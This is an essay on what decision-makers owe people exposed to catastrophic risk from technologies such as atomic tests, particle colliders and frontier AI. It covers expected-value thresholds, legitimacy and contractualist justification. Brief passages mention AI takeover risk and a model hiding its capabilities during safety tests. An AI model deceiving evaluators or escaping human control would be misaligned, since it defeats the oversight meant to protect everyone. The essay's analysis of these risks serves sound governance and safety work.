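# Deciding for Everyone: What Those Who Control Transformative Technology Owe to People Without a Say

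## The problem and the terms it needs

A transformative technology is one that could change the conditions of life for most people, for better or worse, in ways that are hard to undo. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence may be others. The decision-makers are the few scientists, officials or company leaders who in practice determine whether and how to develop or release such a technology. Their decisions affect everyone, including people not yet born, but almost none of the people affected have any part in making them. Moral and political philosophers ask what decision-makers owe to people who have no say, and what makes such decisions right, legitimate or blameworthy.

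Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. A passenger and two close family members are in the back of a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would politely say no.

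He then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5, the company's next AI model. The hoped-for benefit was a very useful product. The danger Häggström has in mind is an AI able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and possibly to kill them all. He sees three differences from the taxi. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new AI model. Eight billion lives are at stake rather than four. And the driver asks the passengers, whereas Altman had asked hardly any of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has.

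Only the missing permission points so clearly in that direction. The stakes are higher on both sides, as Häggström grants, because five minutes is trivial compared with the good a widely used AI model might do. The unknown probability may also be well under 1%, and someone who thought GPT-5 far too weak to take over anything would have put it close to zero. Not knowing the probability is still a reason to demand that the person taking the risk find out more first.

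OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's essay, under the heading *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025). Newer models have since succeeded it, including the two in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. No catastrophe followed GPT-5's release, which is some evidence that the risk was low. But this does little to show that the release was right, because a driver who jumps the bridge will also land safely ninety-nine times in a hundred.

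### The recurring cases

Five real cases come up repeatedly in arguments about such decisions. The oldest is the first atomic test. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them studied the problem and agreed, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory. The project went ahead with the test in July 1945. Häggström takes the report's closing sentence to show that the people in charge acted without being sure. But the report is dated 1946, so it is better evidence of how the physicists regarded their own argument than of what anyone had read before the test.

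In 1999 a similar worry arose over a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, and physicists calculated whether its collisions could destroy the planet. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, and met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a planetary scale, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to releasing a superhuman AI, because either could have enormous effects on virtually everyone.

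Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time, is the case still unfolding. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed more research. Häggström compares this to 1945. Models are now much more capable. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in the company's own safety framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had earlier slowed the release to add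 safety testing. The company therefore set the threshold, judged that its model had crossed it, and decided how long to delay the release.

### Risk, probability and expected value

People use the word "risk" for a bad event, for the chance of the event, and for some mixture of how likely and how bad it is. In the taxi case, the harm is the death of four people, and the probability of that harm is 1%, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 100% (certain). The 1% can be read as a frequency, meaning that if a thousand drivers tried the same jump in the same conditions, about ten would crash. That reading is of little help with the end of the world, which can't be repeated. There, a probability has to express how confident a well-informed person should be, given the evidence, that it will happen.

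The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of four deaths, for example, is 0.04 expected deaths per jump. If a hundred taxis with four people each took this risk, on average one would crash and four people would die. The other ninety-nine would arrive five minutes early, saving their occupants a total of 33 hours, which hardly anyone would consider worth four lives.

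The same arithmetic gives startling results when everyone is at risk. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Häggström supposes that releasing an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who ranks choices by expected deaths alone therefore has to treat this gamble as exactly as bad as the certain death of 8,000 people. Häggström thinks the figure should be given very serious weight, but he will not conclude from it that the release is wrong, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

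A further difficulty is that there may be no known probability to multiply. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand point out that people may be unable to learn the risks of some new technologies until the harm has occurred. For a related reason, Häggström has declined to calculate the odds of disaster from superintelligent AI. He writes that a calculation can produce an at least partly reliable result that was not readily available without it, or it can merely make an argument look more precise than it is. He thinks that, given the uncertainties about superintelligent AI, a calculation could only do the latter. That seems right about elaborate models, but decision-makers still have to judge roughly how large the risk is, because going ahead already commits them to the view that it is small enough.

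Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm that they did not choose. Everyone does it. An ordinary taxi ride puts pedestrians at some risk, and Häggström remarks that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He has in mind the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914. A rule against all risk imposition would forbid nearly everything people do, so imposing a risk cannot by itself make a decision wrong.

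### Three senses of responsibility

If the taxi driver jumps without asking, whether the driver is responsible depends on what we mean by the word. In *Responsibility*, the philosopher Neal Tognazzini (2013) describes a party guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is responsible in the sense of having caused the breakage, just as weather patterns can be responsible for a humid summer. But a host who comes back from the kitchen and angrily asks who is responsible probably wants to know whose fault it is, and perhaps who will pay. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* also distinguishes causing something from being accountable for it, and both from the responsibilities that come with a role, such as a lawyer's towards a client.

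Three senses of responsibility matter most for judging decision-makers. A person can have a duty, which applies before anything has happened, such as a driver's duty to get passengers to their destination alive. A person can be answerable, which means they owe others an account of what they did and why. And a person can be blameworthy, which means they did wrong without a good enough excuse. The usual excuses, ignorance and compulsion, go back to Aristotle.

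These do not always occur together. If a faulty signal showed the bridge as closed and the car went into the canal, the driver would have to answer for the crash but might deserve no blame, depending largely on whether a glance through the windscreen would have revealed the gap. If the driver knowingly jumped the gap and no one was hurt, there would be no deaths to answer for, but the passengers could still demand an explanation and would be right to be furious. The 1945 test resembles the second case. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have, but the people who ordered the test did not know this and could fairly have been asked why they were sure enough to go ahead.

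Distinguishing these senses also helps in reading public statements. An executive who says the company takes responsibility for safety has accepted a duty, but this leaves open whether outsiders may demand an explanation or impose a penalty when something goes wrong.

### Justification and legitimacy

A decision can be good even if the person who made it had no right to make it. Philosophers distinguish between a justified decision, which is morally defensible on its merits, and a legitimate one, which is made by people who have the right to make it.

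The distinction between justification and legitimacy comes from arguments about the state. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) says that justifying an institution means answering the objections that it does wrong or that some alternative would be better. Legitimacy, in the sense he takes from John Locke, is a right to rule over particular people, and it depends on the actual history between ruler and ruled, above all on whether the ruled consented. He gives the example of a minimal state that protects everybody and does nothing objectionable, but that outsiders have imposed entirely by force. That type of state may be justified, but this particular one still has no right to rule the people it was imposed on.

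Philosophers disagree about how sharply to separate justice from legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Philip Pettit thinks that a state can impose a just social order illegitimately and that a legitimate state can fail to bring about justice. John Rawls accepts only the second possibility, because he holds that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. Their dispute concerns whole institutions, but the difference between justice and legitimacy is easier to see in single decisions.

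Stanislav Petrov arguably made a good decision that the rules gave him no right to make. He was the duty officer on 26 September 1983 when Soviet early-warning computers showed several missiles on their way from the United States. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts that protocol called for a nuclear strike in return, and that he breached his instructions by dismissing the alert as a false alarm instead of reporting an attack to his superiors. He doubted the alert because his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and radar had not confirmed these. He was correct, and his judgement was sound given what he knew. Whether he prevented a war is less certain, since his superiors might have doubted the alert too.

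The opposite case, in which a body has the right to decide but decides badly, is easiest to see in an invented example. The residents of a valley all vote for its council. After open hearings and a proper vote, the council approves a cheap dam so that it can finish a year early, even though its own engineers give the dam a 1% chance of bursting. Such a case is hard even to construct for a transformative technology, because everyone on Earth is at risk and no existing body has a mandate from all of them.

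Neither a government nor a company becomes legitimate just by being popular with its subjects or customers. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe that it is, but Simmons objects that a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that an interviewer on American television in November 2025 asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, and he called for regulation. He was conceding a point about legitimacy. One can accept that point and still think his company's decisions have been good, or think them reckless even if a parliament had approved every one.

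### The order of the questions

Someone judging a decision of this kind would sensibly begin with the size of the risk, because a negligible risk may end the inquiry. If the risk is serious, the judge would ask whether the decision-makers could justify it to each person who bears it, which a good overall balance of benefits and harms does not guarantee, and whether those people also stand to gain. The judge would then ask whether they consented and, if billions of them could not, whether anything can stand in for their consent. The next questions are who is entitled to a say and whether the decision-makers had the authority to go ahead. That authority is in real doubt in the case of AI, where Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, find that a few people at very few companies control the choice. If others should have had a say, someone has to work out how to give it to them and who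 speaks for people not yet born. The judge would also need to know what others in a position to act were thinking. Some may have looked at the same evidence and held back, while others may have been racing to act first, and decision-makers often plead that a rival would have done it anyway. Blame and amends come last, since they depend on most of the earlier answers and partly on what happened.

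## Working out how large a risk may be taken

If the inquiry can end once a risk is judged negligible, somebody has to decide how small a negligible risk is. Few people in charge of dangerous projects have named a figure. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* examines five cases in which researchers worried that their work might do so, and finds a stated limit in only three. The highest limit is 2% and the lowest is one in ten billion trillion.

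### Igniting the atmosphere

The oldest of these limits comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, during a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, says that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

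Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller did the fuller analysis in the report dated 1946 that ends by calling for more work. They compared the rate at which burning air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gains are larger. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look worst. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. According to the report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could reach such temperatures.

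A safety factor of 1.6 shows how wrong the physicists could have been about the rates without changing the answer, but not how likely they were to be that wrong. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found nothing in the analysis resembling a risk estimate, and no result from which anyone could derive one.

The famous figure of about three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be higher than that, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

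Some retellings give the odds as one in three million, about nine times smaller than three in one million. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, and a May 2025 newspaper article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, repeats this in nearly the same words. The error almost certainly arose in the retelling, since the passage by Buck that AI Impacts quotes has "three in one million", and Bethe quoted the same odds when he attacked the story in 1976. The later version also leaves out the limit and keeps only the supposed result.

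Bethe rejected the number. He wrote in 1976 that ignition was simply impossible, not a matter of probabilities, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. There are also doubts about the interview. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

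Kent infers that Compton did give the figure, because Compton never corrected a story that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. His silence is weak evidence, especially since he died three years later. But Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations and that the idea continued to trouble him. If so, Compton may have had a rough sense of how much risk he would tolerate but no real estimate of the risk to compare it with.

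AI Impacts calculates that Compton's limit of three in a million, applied to the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that would rule out even a three-in-a-million risk, so he presumably gave more weight to the fear of a German bomb than the remark suggests.

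### The Brookhaven safety reports

By 1999 physicists had a better way to estimate the probability that an experiment would destroy the world. The main worry about the Brookhaven collider was strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary atoms. A negatively charged strangelet that survived long enough might attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Theorists had strong reasons to think this could not happen. They also had some evidence from nature, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years.

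Two groups used that evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk, which the true risk should not exceed if certain assumptions hold. Busza and colleagues, writing for Brookhaven, argued from the Moon's continued existence. Dar and colleagues, writing for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued from the observed rate of exploding stars. For the collider's planned ten years of operation, the Busza group's revised bounds ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. The Dar group's main bound was 2 in 100 million, which the group described as safe and stringent.

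Kent, a physicist himself, objected that these bounds are not small when everybody is at risk. Someone who knows only that a risk is below some figure should ask whether they would go ahead if it were exactly that figure. If they would not, the bound alone is no reassurance. He then multiplies by the population of the time, about six billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

0.00001 × 6,000,000,000 = 60,000 expected deaths

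He then imagines that the collider was certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation. He thinks it clear that no government would have authorised it. He takes two assumptions from standard risk analysis. People are averse to risk, so they would not prefer a gamble to its average result, and the harm to society from many deaths at once is at least the sum of the harms from single deaths. On these assumptions, a chance of killing everyone that works out at 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, so the bound of 2 in 100 million was not good enough by itself.

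The physicists' comments suggest that they had not thought about this. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs at a permitted risk of 2 in 100 million each, which adds up to one expected destruction of the Earth. The first version of the Busza report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed the phrase after Kent complained, and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again.

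Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent reports no argument for this and invites his readers to contemplate the word. The multiplication is not absurd, because anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance invites people to ask what it would mean if the risk were that high. De Rújula's objection does have some support. The bound is an upper limit, so the 120 deaths are an upper limit too. Kent accepts that the true risk was zero if current theory is correct, and the Busza group came to regard the theoretical arguments as sufficient on their own.

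### Borrowing a limit from radiation policy

If 2 in 100 million is too high, what would be low enough? Kent looks for a limit that society already accepts. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to go on reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million a year. An accident of the kind the board had in mind would typically kill about five people. Kent in effect asks what annual chance of killing six billion gives the same number of expected deaths:

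0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

This is one in a million billion per year. He treats it as the most a consistent policy could allow, because it leaves out any special aversion to losing everyone at once and any value placed on future generations.

To include future generations, Kent assumes that ten billion people are alive at any time, that each lives for a hundred years, and that humanity lasts for the remaining billion years of the Earth's life. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, so the limit drops to 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the calculation crude, and whether those possible people should count in this way is a separate question.

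An obvious objection is that Kent counts the possible harms but not the benefits, and nobody would take any risk without some benefit. He considers this partly fair. It doesn't weaken his argument about 120 deaths, because a government that refused to accept 120 certain deaths in exchange for the collider would already have taken the benefits into account. It does weaken the case for the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives could easily be greater than one in a million billion. Kent insists, however, that a laboratory relying on this objection can no longer tell the public that the risk is negligible, and has to argue that it is worth running.

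Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the asteroid test. It would accept an artificial risk smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, perhaps one in a billion a year, because this would add little to the natural risk. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

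He has less to say to people who think his limits would halt research. He replies that careful work beforehand could have lowered the Brookhaven bounds considerably, and that a policy that proved impossible to apply would need rethinking. But lowering a bound from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ takes more than extra care, because a bound that low depends more on how reliable the physicists are than on the physics.

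### When the safety argument is itself wrong

Scientists make mistakes far more often than once in a million billion arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from this. Suppose that experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What they have really estimated is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

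P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the risk if the experts are right, weighted by the chance that they are right. The second is the risk if they are wrong, weighted by the chance of that. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening:

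0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The estimated risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

One in a thousand is a fairly low estimate of the chance that a risk assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. The Dar group's argument took about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Weapons designers at Los Alamos expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The literature on these risks contains errors too. Kent had to correct one of his published bounds by a factor of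 two, and AI Impacts writes 10⁻⁵ as one in ten thousand instead of one in 100,000.

The safety case for the Brookhaven collider had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, since people can only find themselves on a planet that still exists. After correcting for this effect, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

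That episode shows that a good safety argument can contain a mistake that experts miss, but it supports only half of the case, because the mistake turned out to be harmless. The hardest number to defend in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has much idea what it should be. It presumably depends on how the argument was likely to go wrong. Konopinski and his co-authors exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so most of their errors would have meant that the real danger was lower than they calculated. If the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, they could have met Compton's limit of three in a million as long as the chance of ignition given a flaw was below 0.3%. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement that their physics doesn't establish.

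The same reasoning makes extremely small probability estimates hard to take at face value, because nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in remarks at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. They see no plausible way for it to happen, so keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. With the colliders, by contrast, physicists had described a possible mechanism in some detail. Adding independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, as Mangano and Steven Giddings did in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's more powerful machine. They argued that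 any black holes it made would decay, that any which did not decay would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, as the dangerous kind would have to, and that black holes of the dangerous kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### The Faust parameter

AI researchers talk about much larger numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2% if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström reports that Aaronson also had another reason, that many other things threaten to destroy humanity and AI might save us from them.

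For a population of eight billion, a 2% risk is 160 million expected deaths, and it is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aaronson, because a collider or a bomb test does nothing to protect anyone from extinction, and AI might. If people would otherwise face a 10% chance of extinction and AI would cut it to 3%, taking a 2% risk to get the AI would still improve the chance of survival. Whether his figure is acceptable therefore depends on how large the other dangers are, how much AI would reduce them, and whether a slower and safer route would do as well.

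Häggström's main warning concerns how a company might use the number. Aaronson meant it to cover AI development as a whole. If the head of a company treated 2% as acceptable for one new model, the same reasoning would apply to the next model, and to every competitor's. Suppose that each release carries an independent 2% risk. The chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of catastrophe is:

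after 34 releases: 1 − 0.98³⁴ = 49.7%

after 35 releases: 1 − 0.98³⁵ = 50.7%

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

Real releases are not independent. If a model is safe because its developers have found a reliable way to control it, the next one is probably safer too, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are also more capable and could do more damage. Even so, a limit means little until someone specifies what it covers. Compton needed a limit for one explosion, and the Dar group's figure was for ten years of collisions, but an AI company has no obvious last release.

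Most estimates of the actual risk from AI are above 2%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public alarm in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Häggström puts current risk levels well into double digits. AI Impacts quotes two self-described optimists who think a catastrophic AI takeover is roughly 1% likely, but even that comes to 80 million expected deaths if the takeover kills everyone. None of these figures rests on a calculation comparable to the one for nitrogen. They are informed opinions, and they differ so widely that at least some of them must be badly wrong.

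The newspaper article of May 2025 reports Tegmark's proposal that AI companies fill the gap by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. A company could produce a figure, but it would be open to doubt, as Bethe thought Compton's number was. Without an established theory of how such an AI would behave, the chance that the argument behind the figure was flawed would be far above one in a thousand.

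### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Minimizing expected deaths can also require too much. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a billion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. You doubt it, so the stranger raises the threat to a billion billion. If the stranger keeps raising the number and your doubts do not grow as fast, the expected deaths eventually become large enough that, by this rule, you ought to pay. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

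Häggström shows that counting expected deaths can rule out even tiny risks. He would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a new AI model ends civilisation, since he thinks crossing a street carries a greater one. Yet some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future are so large that even 10⁻³⁰ works out at trillions of expected deaths, and nobody could live by a rule that forbade risks that small.

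*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which it needs attention. It treats the worry about tiny probabilities as irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who accepts those claims, but it gives a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a trillion no reason to revise that estimate. Ord and colleagues, however, would ask how anyone could be so confident.

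The worry has little force against the figure of 120 deaths, which doesn't depend on counting future people and uses a probability that Kent compares to a typical American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Individuals ignore a risk that small to themselves, but public authorities routinely add up such risks over a population. The worry is much more serious for the limit of 10⁻²², where both the probability and the number of lives are beyond anything people have experience judging.

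### Who makes the estimate

If Compton set a limit, he did so privately, within a secret project. At Brookhaven, the laboratory's director picked the physicists who assessed the danger. Kent didn't accuse them of bad faith, but he objected that physicists were deciding how much risk was acceptable, with no agreed standard, for an institution that wanted to go ahead. He proposed that people agree on acceptable limits before any particular experiment came up, and that experts with no stake in the experiment help decide whether it met those limits.

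Some industries already work roughly like this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures cannot simply be carried over to a technology that endangers everyone, because a risk of one in a billion per hour, applied to eight billion people, would mean eight expected deaths every hour.

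AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A company names a capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and commits to extra safeguards if tests show that a model has it. Ziosi and colleagues object that this measures what could happen and often leaves out how likely it is, which also depends on who is trying to misuse the model and what defences they face. Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If every company compares its model with the latest one on the market, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

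Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will face after its public release. He adds that a model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do, so the tests are informative only if the model is already trustworthy. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, a reassuring test result gives the risk only on the assumption that the test worked.

Ord and colleagues suggest catching such errors by splitting the assessment between two teams. One team tries to estimate the risk objectively, the other tries to show that the danger is real, and they take turns criticising each other's work. An AI company could form both teams from its own staff, but Kent's objection would still apply unless some members had no stake in the release. A better estimate would not settle how much risk is too much, so the company would still need a limit to compare it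 with.

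## Justifying the risk to each person who bears it

Suppose a company had a good estimate of the risk from its next AI model and expected benefits that far outweighed the expected deaths. Some of the people at risk could still have a fair complaint, because a total does not show who bears the harm. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells an example of this from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. After an accident in a television transmitter room, a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. Hardly anyone thinks Jones should be left to suffer, however many people are watching. But if the viewers' annoyance could be added up, a large enough audience's annoyance would outweigh his pain.

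One explanation is that nobody experiences the total suffering. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people in a room both have toothache, you may say there is twice as much pain, but nobody there is suffering twice as much. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and many conclude from it that a decision has to be justifiable to each person it affects, not just to everybody taken together.

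Jones is already in pain, but people living near a risky experiment face only a chance of harm. Their complaint is harder to identify, especially if nothing goes wrong.

### A right not to be put at risk

The simplest answer is that people have a right not to be put at risk, but an unqualified right would forbid many everyday activities, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, finds the right plausible at first glance, since a right against harm seems to imply a right against the risk of harm. Without qualifications, though, it would forbid driving to work, because the brakes can fail, and using electrical appliances, because they can short-circuit (both examples are from Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*).

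One response is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. According to a project page from Stockholm University, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that anyone who wants to avoid paralysis would have to set one. But the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the threshold, and that a threshold that ignores benefits is implausible. If the limit were one in a million, a man who fired a revolver with two million chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger for fun would stay within it, but a driver who rushed a dying child to hospital at a risk of two in a million to a pedestrian would exceed it.

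The threshold could rise with the benefit, so that the driver may take a larger risk than the man with the revolver. That gives better answers, but the comparison of risks and benefits then decides every case, and the right was meant to limit that comparison. Thomson therefore adds that infringing someone's right can be justified only if at least one person gains sufficiently more than the right-holder loses. Many small benefits to different people are not enough. This protects Jones from the football fans, but it protects people much less when each loses only a tiny chance of survival, because almost any serious benefit to one person is larger than that loss.

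Another solution is to let people infringe the right for a good enough reason, as long as they compensate afterwards. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the view that someone who imposes a risk must, at least in some cases, compensate a person it harms. But it is hard to decide what should trigger the payment. If exposure is enough, every driver owes something to every pedestrian, and the endless claims bring back the paralysis. If only actual harm counts, the sleeping stranger has no claim when the gun doesn't fire, and it is hard to see what a right against risk adds to the ordinary right against harm. Compensation also can't help people who have died, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

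Steigleder argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons", but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. On this view, imposing a risk requires sufficient reasons if generally permitting it would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed. Other risks need no such justification, because a general ban on them would restrict everyone's freedom too much. This would explain why people don't have to justify crossing the street but do have to justify building a nuclear reactor. An AI model that might kill everyone clearly needs justification too, and the question is then what counts as a sufficient reason.

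Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, accepts that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but thinks other considerations can override it. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) report in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that he thinks people may put someone at risk if and only if the risk is part of a shared social practice of risk-taking that benefits that person. Driving clearly meets this condition, because each driver endangers the others a little and all of them get the use of the roads. A factory that endangers a village and sells everything it makes abroad would not meet it, however large the total benefit, unless the villagers gained in some other way.

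Hansson's test fits AI less well than driving. A farmer in Malawi does not endanger the staff of an AI company in return, so the exchange has to be risk for benefits, such as better medicine, and the company would need some reason to think that the farmer will get them. In a system of many small risks, people who have borne more than their share can also receive more later, which isn't possible with a single gamble on everyone's survival.

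### Prospects or outcomes

According to Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one affected could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, and contractualists compare these objections one at a time. Jones's objection to leaving the broadcast on is much stronger than any single viewer's objection to interrupting it, so the broadcast should be interrupted, however many people are watching.

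Risk makes this harder, because there are two ways to measure a person's complaint. Ex ante contractualists look at people's prospects beforehand, and discount a harm by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists look at how people actually fare, and count the harm in full for whoever suffers it. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, contrasts the two views with a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill one million children unless they get a vaccine, and there is only enough capacity to produce one of these:

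- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with one permanently paralysed leg.
- The unreliable vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving completely unharmed, and a 0.1% chance that it does nothing and the child dies. The chances for different children are independent.
- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children completely unharmed, but because of their genes it is certain to do nothing for 1,000 others, and everyone knows who they are.

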